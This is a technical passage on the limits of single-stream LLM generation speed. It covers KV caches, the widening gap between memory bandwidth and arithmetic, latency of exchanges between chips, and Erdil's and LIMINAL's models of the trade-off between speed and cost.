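Designers have greatly reduced the size of the cache. In GPT-3, every attention head had its own keys and values. A text of 128K tokens, longer than GPT-3 could handle, would have needed a 618 GB cache, more than the model's 350 GB of weights. In Llama 3 70B, each of the 8 key-value heads serves 8 query heads, so the cache is one-eighth the size it would be without sharing.

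DeepSeek's models use latent attention, which stores one compressed vector per token in each layer instead of separate keys and values for every head. Patel and Singh estimate that this makes the cache roughly ten times smaller than in the GPT-3 design. Erdil explains that it also requires about four times as much arithmetic in the attention step of DeepSeek-V3. This tradeoff is usually worthwhile for a single stream, because the chip has spare arithmetic capacity. With long texts, the extra arithmetic can even replace memory as the limit on attention in such models.

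### Response times of GPT and Claude models

The companies behind the leading closed models don't publish their attention designs, but outsiders can measure how response time grows with prompt length. In 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI did this for two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. OpenAI charges twice the normal input price for prompts over 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic's price per token stays the same, and Epoch AI wanted to know whether response times differed in a similar way.

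Epoch AI sent each model prompts ranging from about 50,000 to 850,000 or 900,000 tokens, mostly text from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books. Reasoning was switched off, and the model had to reply with the single word "OK". Every prompt contained a fresh 16-digit number near the start, so the provider could not reuse stored results for the text after it. Epoch AI sent each model between 30 and 112 requests, one at a time and with the lengths shuffled, and measured the time until the first text arrived. It then fitted a curve to each model's times.

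The first two columns of the table come from those fits, which use a quadratic curve for the GPT models and a straight line for the Claude models. The last two columns show how much longer the wait would be if the prompt had another 10,000 tokens.

| Model | Wait at 50,000 tokens | Wait at 850,000 tokens | Added by 10,000 tokens at 100,000 | Added by 10,000 tokens at 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
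| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.9 s | 11.2 s | 0.071 s | 0.216 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.2 s | 18.0 s | 0.136 s | 0.324 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.1 s | 11.5 s | 0.129 s | 0.129 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7 s | 20.1 s | 0.218 s | 0.218 s |

For the GPT models, each additional stretch of text adds more processing time than the last, as expected if every token attends to all the tokens before it (full attention). Sonnet's times grow linearly. Epoch AI concludes that full attention plays a much smaller part in the Claude models. The evidence for Sonnet is strong, but Opus's times varied so much that its curve could plausibly bend as much as Terra's. The difference had little practical effect within the lengths tested, since Terra and Sonnet took almost the same time at 850,000 tokens.

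Later measurements suggest that OpenAI may be changing its approach. GPT-6 Astra still showed clear curvature, but the quadratic part was 59 per cent smaller in GPT-6.1 Sol than in GPT-6 Sol.

These times measure prefill plus a single token, and prefill of a long prompt is limited mainly by arithmetic, so they don't show how fast the models generate text after a long prompt. Some designs would speed up both prefill and generation. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, two Chinese open models, use full attention in only one layer out of four, and the other layers have no cache that grows with the text. Latent attention shrinks the cache but leaves the quadratic arithmetic of prefill in place, so a GPT model with a strongly curved line could still generate text quickly after a long prompt.

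### Why memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic

In 1995, the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee predicted a "memory wall". Processors and memory were both improving exponentially, but processors were improving faster, so the gap between them would also grow exponentially and programs would spend more and more time waiting for data. Gholami and colleagues checked this against hardware from the following decades. Every two years, the peak arithmetic speed of servers grew by a factor of 3, memory bandwidth by 1.6 and the bandwidth of links between chips by 1.4. Over 20 years, that is about a 60,000-fold increase in arithmetic speed, 100-fold in memory bandwidth and 30-fold in link bandwidth.

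Part of the growth in arithmetic rate probably came from switching to smaller number formats, which are easier to multiply. Gholami and colleagues attribute more than a tenfold gain to the move from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers alone. Ma and Patterson keep the format fixed at 64 bits and find a smaller gap between arithmetic and bandwidth growth. From 2012 to 2022, the arithmetic rate of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold and their bandwidth rose 17-fold.

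The difference has physical causes. Arithmetic units fill the area of a chip, so smaller transistors make room for more of them. Connections to memory run along the chip's edge, which doesn't get longer when transistors shrink. The bandwidth of an HBM stack is the number of its data pins times the speed of each pin. The first HBM in 2013 had 1,024 pins at 1 gigabit per second, or 128 GB per second. The number of pins stayed the same until HBM4 doubled it in 2026, so all the gains in between came from faster pins. At HBM4's standard speed of 8 gigabits per second, eight stacks deliver 16.4 TB per second, so Rubin's 19.2 TB per second requires pins faster than the standard.

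Ma and Patterson report that the price of HBM, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, also rose by 35 per cent from 2023 to 2025, because taller stacks of denser chips are harder to manufacture and package. Ordinary DDR4 memory became much cheaper over a similar period. The capacity of memory chips is growing more slowly too. A fourfold increase used to take three to six years, but the latest one, starting from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014, will take more than ten.

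Part of the gap between arithmetic and bandwidth came from design choices. According to Gholami and colleagues, designers of AI chips have concentrated on peak arithmetic, and they could give up some of it for a better balance with bandwidth. AMD's MI455X moves partly in this direction. ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware, calls it one of the rare chips with more bandwidth per FLOP than its predecessor. The site attributes the improvement to a memory connection three times as wide, with twelve stacks of HBM4 instead of eight stacks of the previous type. Each pin is slightly slower than before, at about 7.6 gigabits per second instead of 8.

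NVIDIA's recent chips don't fit the old trend neatly either. From the H100 to Rubin, bandwidth rose 5.7-fold, while arithmetic speed rose 8.8-fold at 8 bits but only fourfold at 16 bits. For a single stream, bandwidth matters more than its ratio to arithmetic speed, because arithmetic takes up so little of the time. A 5.7-fold increase in bandwidth makes a model of fixed size up to 5.7 times faster. An operator who wants more bandwidth than one GPU offers can split the model over several. Each GPU then reads only its own part, but the GPUs have to exchange results in every layer.

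## Why adding chips stops making one copy faster

If reading the weights takes up most of the time per token, dividing them among more chips helps, but the chips then have to wait for one another in every layer. Eight H100s that each hold an eighth of a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits can read it in 2.6 milliseconds instead of 20.9, which raises the limit for one stream from 48 to 383 tokens per second. By the same arithmetic, which ignores the waiting, a thousand H100s would reach 48,000 tokens per second, more than 5,000 times human speed on Steinhardt's scale. Real systems come nowhere near that.

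An operator can divide a model by giving each chip a block of whole layers, which is called pipeline parallelism. This makes room for a large model but doesn't speed up a single stream. A chip can't start on a token until the previous one has finished with it, so the chips read their parts of the model one after another and the total reading time stays the same. To shorten it, all the chips have to work on the same layer at once, an approach called tensor parallelism.

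### How chips share a layer

The last step of attention in Llama 3 70B multiplies a vector of 8,192 numbers by a table with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. Each output number is the sum of 8,192 products, one for each row. If eight chips hold 1,024 rows each, every chip can add up only 1,024 of the products for each output number, so it ends up with 8,192 partial sums. In the all-reduce that follows, the chips add their partial sums together, and each receives the complete vector. The next step cannot begin until the all-reduce is finished.

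Engineers can avoid some of these exchanges by cutting some tables by columns instead. A chip that holds 1,024 whole columns can compute its 1,024 output numbers without data from other chips, though it won't have the other chips' outputs. In the feed-forward network, engineers cut the first table by columns and the second by rows. Each chip's outputs from the first table are then the inputs it needs for its rows of the second, so one all-reduce at the end is enough. Attention works the same way if each chip handles its own heads. That leaves two all-reduces per layer, or 160 per token in a model with 80 layers.

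This method suits small groups of chips. Erdil explains that for large groups it is better to cut each table in both directions. Each of the layer's four successive multiplications then needs its own exchange: the one that produces the queries, keys and values, the one at the end of attention, and the two in the feed-forward network.

When chips exchange small messages, nearly all the delay is fixed overhead. *Where tensor-parallel inference hits the NVLink wall* (2026), a blog post with measurements on a server of H100s, reports a rate of 366 GB per second for large all-reduces. At that rate, the 16 KB vector for one token would take 45 nanoseconds. But every all-reduce below 64 KB took about 23 microseconds regardless of size, because the time was spent starting the exchange and following its protocol. With 160 exchanges, that comes to 3.7 milliseconds per token. Even if the chips read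 and multiplied instantly, one stream would get at most about 270 tokens per second.

Other figures for H100s are similar. Erdil puts the fixed delay at 30 microseconds for one of the protocols in NVIDIA's communication library, even when the message is a single byte. When NVIDIA ran Google's Gemma 2 on eight H100s, with messages of about 30 KB, all-reduces took about 23 per cent of decoding time. The chips could not overlap them with the work before or after.

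Links with more bandwidth would barely speed up a single stream. Erdil estimates that bandwidth becomes the main limit on the speed of an exchange only above about 10 MB, which would require 500 or more streams per GPU.

The delay grows once a model no longer fits in one server. PSSG's *Beyond NCCL*, from a research group at the University of Maryland, notes that models such as Llama 405B can need 16 to 32 GPUs even for modest batches, while a server typically has four to eight with fast links between them. From the code of NVIDIA's library, Erdil derives a formula for the time of one all-reduce in microseconds:

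6.8 + 1.2 × (GPUs per server − 1) + 10 × log<sub>2</sub>(servers),

where both numbers count only the GPUs and servers taking part in that exchange. Eight GPUs in one server need 15 microseconds, and each doubling of the number of servers adds ten more. Over 160 exchanges, one doubling costs 1.6 milliseconds per token.

### Time lost in starting each job

Delays also arise inside a single chip. A GPU runs a series of small programs called kernels, each of which does one job, such as a matrix multiplication, and the server's CPU has to launch every one. When many streams run together, each kernel runs long enough for the CPU to launch the next one before it finishes. With one stream, as LMSYS's *Chasing the Batch-1 Floor* (2026) points out, there is no batch to spread the launch time over, so the user waits for all of it.

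*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) measured language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four kinds of NVIDIA GPU, running one stream at a time. *The Physical AI Inference Gap*, also by Chen, gives a worked example of a model with 28 layers and about ten kernels per layer. The H100 had to read 13.16 GB per token, which should take 3.93 milliseconds at full memory bandwidth but took 14.83. The stream got 67 tokens per second instead of the 254 that memory bandwidth would have allowed.

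Chen attributes the gap mainly to the processor launching kernels one at a time. A tool called CUDA Graphs avoids these individual launches by recording the sequence of kernels once and then replaying it. This made decoding 1.26 times as fast. A gain of that size would bring the example down to 11.8 milliseconds, still three times the memory limit, so launches by the processor can't explain the entire gap. Part of the rest probably arises because recorded kernels still start and finish one after another, and each is too short to keep the memory busy throughout.

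A more radical solution is to merge the whole pass, from the first layer to the last, into one kernel. The GPU's cores then start each piece of work as soon as its inputs are ready, and can begin fetching weights for the next layer while an exchange is under way. TileRT, a decoding engine for standard GPUs, is also designed to reduce these gaps between jobs. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, it already runs MiMo V2.5 Pro UltraSpeed and GLM 5.1 HighSpeed, fast versions of two Chinese models, for customers. Such software can remove most of the launch overhead, but the chips still have to exchange their partial sums.

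### Steinhardt's argument for much faster models

Steinhardt's *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (2022) estimates the speed of a forward pass when every GPU does at least 40 per cent of the arithmetic it is capable of, and then how much faster the pass could be if the operator were willing to waste more of the hardware's capacity. When a reader wondered why he had looked into this, Steinhardt replied that if future AI systems do research and development, it matters how quickly they do it.

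His answer rests on the geometry of matrix multiplication. When a batch of streams passes through a layer, the work has three dimensions: the input numbers, the output numbers and the streams. Splitting each dimension in half divides the work among eight GPUs, each of which does an eighth of the arithmetic. The tables that a GPU reads or exchanges have only two dimensions, so each GPU's share of a table is a quarter of the original. If reading and communication limit the speed, the pass takes a quarter of the time on eight times as many GPUs. Each token then uses twice as much GPU time, so utilization halves.

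Speed thus quadruples each time utilization halves. A drop from 40 per cent to 5 per cent is three halvings, so the model would run 64 times faster on 512 times as many GPUs. The geometry does not prevent an operator from adding still more GPUs to gain speed.

Erdil accepts the geometric argument and asks why, if it is right, companies don't serve their models far faster. The argument is based on the bytes and operations each GPU handles, both of which shrink as more GPUs share the work. It leaves out the minimum delay of each exchange between GPUs, which applies however little data is sent and grows with the number of GPUs taking part.

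### Erdil's latency model

Erdil's simplest model of this effect covers a dense model with a short text. It treats the network as having unlimited bandwidth but a fixed delay per message, and adds the waiting time to the reading time:

time per token = L × r × t × 2(√N − 1) + W ÷ (N × B).

Here L is the number of layers, r is the number of all-reduces per layer, and t is the time a message takes to travel between neighbouring chips. N is the number of chips, W is the size of the weights in bytes, and B is the memory bandwidth of one chip.

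The square root comes from cutting the tables in both directions. The N chips form a grid with √N along each side, and each all-reduce involves only one line of the grid. Erdil assumes that the chips in a line pass their messages around a ring. A ring of R chips takes R − 1 hops to add up the partial sums and another R − 1 to give every chip the results, so a line of √N chips takes 2(√N − 1) hops.

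As N grows, the second term shrinks and the first grows without limit, so there must be a number of chips at which the total is smallest. To find it, write a for L × r × t and M for W ÷ B, the time one chip would need to read the whole model. The time per token is then 2a(√N − 1) + M ÷ N. Its derivative with respect to N is a ÷ √N − M ÷ N<sup>2</sup>, which is zero when N<sup>3/2</sup> = M ÷ a. The best number of chips is therefore

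N = (M ÷ a)<sup>2/3</sup>,

and putting this back into the formula gives the shortest possible time per token:

3 × a<sup>2/3</sup> × M<sup>1/3</sup> − 2a.

A single chip is fastest if M is smaller than a, because even the first exchange would take more time than the second chip saves.

For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, W is 140 GB. One H100 would need 41.8 milliseconds to read that much if it fit in the chip's memory, so M is 41.8 milliseconds. Erdil assumes four all-reduces per layer and one microsecond per hop, which is about the best that NVIDIA's library allows. With 80 layers, a is 0.32 milliseconds. M is then 131 times as large as a, and 131<sup>2/3</sup> is about 26. The table shows what the formula gives for other numbers of chips.

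| H100s | Reading the weights | Waiting for exchanges | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.9 ms | 0.3 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 5.2 ms | 1.2 ms | 156 |
| 16 | 2.6 ms | 1.9 ms | 221 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 236 |
| 64 | 0.7 ms | 4.5 ms | 195 |
| 256 | 0.2 ms | 9.6 ms | 102 |

On these assumptions, adding chips can't raise the speed above 236 tokens per second, because the extra chips spend their time waiting. Erdil's own figure for the maximum is 234, and the difference is due to rounding. Going from 16 chips to 26 barely increases the speed, and the model is slower with 256 chips than with eight.

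He also calculates maximum speeds on H100s of 966 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, using 11 chips, and 86 for Google's PaLM 540B, using 79. GPT-4 would reach 56 on 173 chips, if an outside report of its design is right. In 2024, the fastest provider using NVIDIA chips served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second, or 41 per cent of its calculated maximum, and Llama 3 70B at about 150, or 64 per cent.

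The hop time of one microsecond is too low because it leaves out the fixed delay of starting an exchange. But the formula also underestimates speed by assuming that chips sit idle during an exchange, when they could be loading the next weights into their on-chip cache. One layer of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 1.75 GB at 16 bits, which fits in the combined cache of 35 H100s. If those chips could overlap all their reading with the exchanges, only the 3.1 milliseconds of waiting would remain, and the speed would be about 320 tokens per second.

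Model designers can also reduce the number of exchanges in series. PaLM runs each layer's attention and feed-forward network in parallel, which can cut that number from four to two. By the formula, the same change would raise the maximum speed of a model the size of Llama 3 70B to about 360 tokens per second.

### Square roots and cube roots

For large models, the term 2a is small enough to ignore, and the shortest time per token is roughly 3 × a<sup>2/3</sup> × M<sup>1/3</sup>. Memory bandwidth affects only M, so speed rises with the cube root of bandwidth, and an eightfold increase in bandwidth only doubles the speed. Quantizing from 16 bits to 4 likewise makes a model about 1.6 times faster when it is already spread over the best number of chips, compared with four times faster on a single chip. The hop time is part of a, which has the larger exponent, so reducing a eightfold would make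 the model four times as fast.

These are approximations, and the full formula gives slightly different results for Llama 3 70B. If an operator replaces the H100s with Rubin GPUs, which have 5.7 times the bandwidth, and each hop still takes one microsecond, the maximum speed rises from 236 tokens per second on 26 chips to about 480 on 8 chips. Keeping the H100s and shortening each hop to an eighth of a microsecond would raise the maximum more, to about 880 tokens per second on 103 chips. Memory bandwidth is the main limit for hobbyists who run a model on one GPU, but Erdil concludes that the delay of exchanges between chips is the bigger constraint for models spread over many chips.

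Increasing model size slows generation less across many chips than on a single chip, where a model with a hundred times the parameters takes a hundred times as long to read. A bigger model can make good use of more chips, which offsets part of the extra reading, but it also tends to have more layers and so more exchanges. In the dense models that Erdil refers to, the number of layers grows roughly with the fourth root of the parameter count P. The time per token then grows as P<sup>1/6</sup> × P<sup>1/3</sup>, or the square root of P, so a model a hundred times larger runs at a tenth of the speed.

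This square-root rule fits the data well. Google researchers measured best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Given the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. Given 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, it predicts 135 for a 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for a 405-billion-parameter model. Both match what providers achieved in 2024. The rule holds for dense models on a given kind of hardware and does not directly cover mixture-of-experts models.

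Making a model deeper slows it more than making it wider. Doubling the number of layers doubles the time per token, but doubling the length of the vectors increases it only by a factor of about 1.6, even though that quadruples the number of weights.

### LIMINAL

Erdil's model describes 2024's hardware and software. Sankaralingam's *Serving Intelligence*, a study at NVIDIA, estimates how fast present and near-future chips could run if engineers made the exchanges much quicker. For each operation in a layer, its model, LIMINAL, divides the bytes to read by the combined memory bandwidth of all the chips, and the FLOPs to perform by their combined arithmetic rate. It then adds a delay for every exchange. The user chooses this delay, so unlike Erdil's it doesn't automatically grow with the number of chips.

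The choice of delay therefore matters a great deal. For groups of eight chips, the study sets it at 200 nanoseconds, about a hundredth of the 23 microseconds measured on H100s. For groups of 128, it tries values from 200 nanoseconds to 10 microseconds and finds substantial gains below 2.5 microseconds.

LIMINAL has several versions with different titles, models and numbers. The speeds in this table come from Sankaralingam's talk, which has the newer figures and covers more models. They are maximum speeds for a single user with ordinary HBM3 memory and fast switches between the chips.

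| Model | 8 chips | 128 chips | Gain from 16 times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 80 | 780 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 381 | 2,100 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 522 | 2,400 | 4.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1,300 | 3,800 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 863 | 1,900 | 2.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3,200 | 5,000 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2,700 | 3,900 | 1.4 |
| Kimi K2 | does not fit | 2,600 | |

The gain is largest for Llama 3 405B, which is dense and reads by far the most parameters per token. Qwen3-30B reads only about 3 billion parameters per token. Eight chips already read these quickly, so adding 120 more saves little time.

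LIMINAL's 2,100 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B is nine times Erdil's maximum. Half as many bytes per weight and slightly faster memory explain a small part of the difference, but most of it comes from faster exchanges between chips. With 128 chips at 4 TB per second each, reading the weights takes 0.13 of the 0.48 milliseconds available per token, which leaves about 4 microseconds per layer for everything else. Erdil's formula gives 83 microseconds per layer for exchanges alone among that many chips. The two results are compatible because Erdil's is roughly what NVIDIA's standard library permitted, while LIMINAL's is what the same kind of memory could deliver with far better communication.

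Better memory alone increases speed by a limited amount. Sankaralingam estimates that more bandwidth can double or triple the speed, after which the delay of exchanges becomes the main limit. For Llama 3 405B, HBM4 or DRAM stacked directly on the processor would roughly double the speed. With a text of 128K tokens, stacked DRAM, chips that use only SRAM, and wafer-scale chips with fast exchanges would sustain between 1,500 and 2,800 tokens per second, depending on the model.

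The study concludes that going much beyond 10,000 tokens per second will take better hardware and new algorithms, meaning models that need less memory and computation and allow more work in parallel. According to the talk, established technology can "easily" reach 5,000 tokens per second for one user, while 50,000 to 100,000 would require new algorithms and hardware that is better at caching, fetching data early and synchronizing chips. These thresholds are not proven limits, because they depend on today's model designs and on how short an exchange between chips the study considers feasible.

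An assessment in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) describes LIMINAL as surprisingly accurate for such a simple model, with an average error of 14.3 per cent against measurements on H100s. It adds that LIMINAL calculates a maximum speed and that real systems reach 60 to 80 per cent of it, partly because launch delays vary so much.

### Speeds reached on GPUs

The fastest GPU systems now far exceed Erdil's figures for large models. In June 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi announced a speed of 1,000 tokens per second for MiMo-V2.5-Pro UltraSpeed, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. According to The Context's *Xiaomi pushed a 1T model to 1000 tokens/s* (2026), it runs on a single server with eight GPUs that anyone can buy. By the square-root rule, a dense model of that size would generate about 36 tokens per second on 2024 hardware.

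Most of that difference doesn't contradict Erdil's model. MiMo reads only a fraction of its weights for each token, and eight GPUs in one server avoid the slow exchanges between servers. The figure of 1,000 tokens per second is also Xiaomi's own claim. The closest model in LIMINAL's table, Kimi K2, also has about a trillion parameters and could reach 2,600 tokens per second on 128 chips.

Llama 4 Maverick allows a closer comparison, because LIMINAL covers the same model on the same number of chips. NVIDIA's May 2025 result was just over 1,000 tokens per second on eight B200s, four times the best previous speed on that hardware. LIMINAL's ceiling is 1,300 tokens per second for eight chips with half the B200's memory bandwidth. Erdil's formula gives about 1,070 for eight B200s at 8 bits, using Maverick's 48 layers and Sankaralingam's count of 15 billion active parameters.

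Of the three similar numbers, only NVIDIA's includes speculative decoding, which yields more than one token per pass on average. The B200s must therefore have completed fewer than 1,000 passes per second, perhaps far fewer. Even a carefully tuned system ran fewer passes per second than both models allow.

Less well-tuned systems are further behind. When LMSYS began work on Ling-3.0-flash, another mixture-of-experts model, a single stream ran at 288 tokens per second on four Blackwell GPUs (the same generation as the B200), also with speculative decoding.

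### How much time physics leaves for each exchange

The speed of light sets a limit that better engineering can't remove. Suppose an AI model has 100 layers and the chips exchange data three times per layer. Three is between the two exchanges per layer for a small group of chips and the four in Erdil's model. Each token then needs 300 exchanges, one after another. The table shows how much time is available for each exchange if arithmetic and reading from memory take no time.

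| Tokens per second | Time per token | Time per exchange | Distance light travels in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 ms | 3.3 µs | 1 km |
| 10,000 | 100 µs | 333 ns | 100 m |
| 100,000 | 10 µs | 33 ns | 10 m |

At 23 microseconds per exchange, such a model could not exceed 145 tokens per second. With LIMINAL's 200 nanoseconds, 300 exchanges take 60 microseconds, so the model could reach 10,000 tokens per second if the chips did all their reading in the 40 microseconds left for each token. Reading 70 GB of weights in that time would take the combined memory bandwidth of about 90 Rubin GPUs. At 100,000 tokens per second, each token would have to take only 10 microseconds, so even 200-nanosecond exchanges would be six times too slow.

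At that speed, distance becomes a serious problem, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cover less than 7 metres in 33 nanoseconds. The chips also need time to read the weights. If reading 70 GB of weights took half of the time, the machine would need the bandwidth of about 730 Rubin GPUs, and each exchange would have 17 nanoseconds, in which a signal in fibre travels 3.3 metres. More chips are harder to fit into such a small space. Memory latency also takes up part of the time.

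Today's delays are far longer than these physical limits require. Light travels a metre, more than the usual distance between two GPUs in a server, in 3.3 nanoseconds. An exchange of 23 microseconds takes about 7,000 times as long. Nearly all of that time goes to software, protocol and switching, which engineers can shorten. They can't eliminate the time a signal needs to travel, or the need for a layer to wait for the result of the layer before it.

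The number of exchanges is also a design choice. Yudkowsky and Soares's factor of 10,000 corresponds to 84,000 tokens per second, which leaves 40 nanoseconds for each of 300 exchanges. A model with 50 wider layers and two exchanges per layer would have 119 nanoseconds for each exchange, if its designers could make it as capable as the deeper model. That is still well below the 200 nanoseconds that LIMINAL assumes an exchange takes even with eight chips.

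## Trading the speed of one copy against the number of copies

Giving a whole machine to one stream is fast but expensive. A single stream leaves the arithmetic units mostly idle, and one reading of the weights can serve many streams, so the operator can run many more copies on the same machine at almost no extra cost.

### The critical batch size

Suppose a model has N parameters of p bytes each, and a chip with memory bandwidth B and arithmetic rate C advances b streams together. Reading the weights takes p × N ÷ B seconds and the arithmetic takes 2 × N × b ÷ C. Erdil sets the two equal to find the critical batch size:

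b* = p × C ÷ (2 × B).

N cancels, so the result depends on the chip and the number format but not on the size of the model. For an H100 at 16 bits, p is 2 bytes, C is about 990 trillion FLOPs per second and B is 3.35 TB per second. This gives 295 streams, the same as at 8 bits, because each weight is twice the size and the chip multiplies half as fast.

The table shows the effect on a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits on one H100. It uses Erdil's rental price of $2 per hour and leaves out KV caches.

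| Streams | Time per token | Tokens per second for each stream | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 ms | 48 | $11.60 |
| 32 | 20.9 ms | 48 | $0.36 |
| 295 | 20.9 ms | 48 | $0.04 |
| 590 | 41.7 ms | 24 | $0.04 |

In this simplest case, there is no tradeoff between speed and cost. Up to 295 streams, each added stream lowers the cost per token for all of them without slowing any down. Beyond that, each added stream slows all of them and the cost per token stays the same, so an operator with more customers should start a second copy of the model on another chip.

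A mixture-of-experts model needs a larger batch because each expert serves only some of the streams. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, estimates the batch size in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope* by multiplying the 300 or so by the ratio of total to active parameters. For DeepSeek-V3 he uses a ratio of 8 and gets about 2,400 streams. The parameter counts he cites in the same lecture, 700 billion total and 37 billion active, would give a ratio of 19 and about 5,700 streams.

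### KV caches and the cheapest speed

The H100 in the table could not run 295 streams in practice, because the memory left after loading the weights has room for only about 100 tokens of text per stream.

With long texts, the time needed to read the caches matters as much as the space they take up. Erdil uses the example of Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters and a cache of about 360 KB per token of text. After 100,000 tokens, the chips have to read 36 GB of cache for each new token in each stream, while the weights at 16 bits come to 244 GB. With about seven or more streams, the chips spend more time reading caches than weights. At $2 per H100-hour, the cache reads alone cost $6.06 per million tokens, and larger batches don't reduce this because each stream has its own cache. DeepSeek-V3 stores about 60 KB per token, so the same reads should cost around a sixth as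 much.

These costs also limit what a provider can save by going slowly. Pope's rule of thumb is that a GPU should read its whole memory about once per pass, which takes around 20 milliseconds on most generations of HBM. Weights and caches already fill the memory, so a slower pass would only leave time to read something twice. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a "slow mode" wouldn't be much cheaper than normal service, because each stream still needs its own arithmetic and cache reads. mlechner's *The Economics of LLM Inference* points out that services that return results within a day can still save money by using hardware that would otherwise be idle at night.

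### Why top speed costs more than the simple model predicts

In the simple latency model from Erdil's paper, running a large model at its top speed can cost only about three times the minimum per token. With enough chips to reach that speed, each chip spends about a third of its time reading weights and two-thirds waiting for exchanges. If the machine runs a critical batch, arithmetic fills all of the reading time, so the chips are fully busy for about a third of the time. For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits on 26 H100s, the exact cost factor is 2.6. Each of the 295 streams would get 236 tokens per second, at $0.21 per million tokens instead of $0.08.

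Erdil calls this result unrealistic because it assumes that the links between chips have unlimited bandwidth. Streams share each reading of the weights, but every stream adds its own vector to each exchange between chips. Erdil calculates that with vectors of 10,000 numbers and 100 streams per GPU, the extra data adds about 16 microseconds to each all-reduce on a server of eight H100s. Over 320 all-reduces, that adds about 5 milliseconds per token, which is more than the simple model's total of 4.2 milliseconds. A provider that wants more speed therefore has to run fewer streams, which raises the cost per token because fewer streams share each reading of the weights.

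His full model includes this effect, along with KV caches, experts, launch delays and chips that fall short of their peak rates. For each AI model, it computes a frontier, the lowest cost per token at each speed. The next table compares an efficient point on that frontier with the top speed, assuming short texts, H100s at $2 per hour and speculative decoding. The last column divides the machine's rent by the output of the single stream it serves.

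| Model | Efficient setup | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens | Top speed | Cost per million tokens at top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (8-bit) | 7 GPUs, 136 streams | 107 | $0.27 | 189 on 24 GPUs | $71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (8-bit) | 54 GPUs, 247 streams | 116 | $1.10 | 215 on 14 GPUs | $36 |
| Mixtral 8×22B (16-bit) | 23 GPUs, 197 streams | 128 | $0.54 | 199 on 125 GPUs | $349 |
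| Llama 3.1 405B (8-bit) | 8 GPUs, 58 streams | 61 | $1.31 | 122 on 48 GPUs | $219 |
| GPT-4 (16-bit, design as reported) | 100 GPUs, 213 streams | 61 | $4.53 | 106 on 460 GPUs | $2,410 |

No model gets more than twice its efficient speed. For Llama 3 70B, 1.8 times the speed costs about 260 times as much per token. DeepSeek-V3 has the smallest cost increase, 33 times, because a single stream reads so few experts that 14 GPUs are enough. The last column is an extreme case, since a dense model could run a few more streams with hardly any loss of speed, and the streams would share the cost.

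What counts as "efficient" here depends on what customers want. Erdil assumes that they value a token in proportion to its speed raised to some power and pick the setup with the most value per dollar. He writes that a power of about 3 fits what providers offered in 2024, although he uses 4 in the heading of his list of setups. With a power of 3, a customer would pay up to eight times as much per token for twice the speed.

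Better technology improves the whole trade-off between speed and cost. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights takes the efficient setup for Llama 3 70B from 83 tokens per second at $0.70 to 122 at $0.23. From the V100 to the H100, each generation of NVIDIA GPUs made a stream only about 25 per cent faster at the same cost per token.

### One fast copy or 380 ordinary ones

*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the LIMINAL study, gives figures for both ends of this trade-off on the same machine. The machine has 128 chips, each with 96 GB of memory and 4 TB per second of bandwidth, and runs Llama 3 405B with contexts of 128K tokens. A single user gets 743 tokens per second. When the machine serves as many users as fit in its memory, it produces about 16,000 tokens per second in total, but each user gets only 42. Dividing the total by the rate per user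 gives about 380 simultaneous users.

Their formula also gives the points in between. On this machine, a token takes 0.57 milliseconds for exchanges, 0.72 for reading the weights and another 0.06 for each stream's KV cache. The last column uses Steinhardt's human rate of 8.4 tokens per second.

| Streams | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total | Speed relative to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
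| 1 | 743 | 743 | 88 |
| 10 | 530 | 5,300 | 63 |
| 18 | 422 | 7,600 | 50 |
| 50 | 233 | 11,700 | 28 |
| 100 | 137 | 13,700 | 16 |
| 380 | 42 | 16,000 | 5 |

One copy at full speed therefore takes the place of about 380 copies at ordinary speed. It runs 18 times as fast as each of them, so the machine produces less than a twentieth as many tokens as it would running all 380.

Most of that loss comes near the top speed. Going from 380 streams to 100 makes each stream more than three times as fast and cuts total output by about a seventh. Going from ten streams to one cuts output by six-sevenths, and the remaining stream runs only 40 per cent faster. By then the caches take so little time that removing them hardly helps, and the time spent on the exchanges and the weights, which ten streams had shared, serves only one.

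The ordinary speed of 42 tokens per second follows from the memory's size and bandwidth. With 380 streams the memory is full, and reading its 96 GB at 4 TB per second takes 24 milliseconds, the time each stream takes to produce one token. Pope's rule gives the same answer.

With shorter texts, adding streams slows each one much less. At 4K tokens, the machine could run about 12,000 streams at 28 tokens per second, and by the same formula 100 streams would still get about 680 each, against 776 for one alone. Davies and colleagues report a similar effect for Llama 3 70B at that length, where cutting each user's speed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second makes the machine nearly 30 times as efficient per watt. The formula probably overestimates speeds at intermediate numbers of streams, because it assumes a fixed delay for every exchange between chips, however many vectors they send. It therefore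 omits the limit on link bandwidth that steepens Erdil's frontier.

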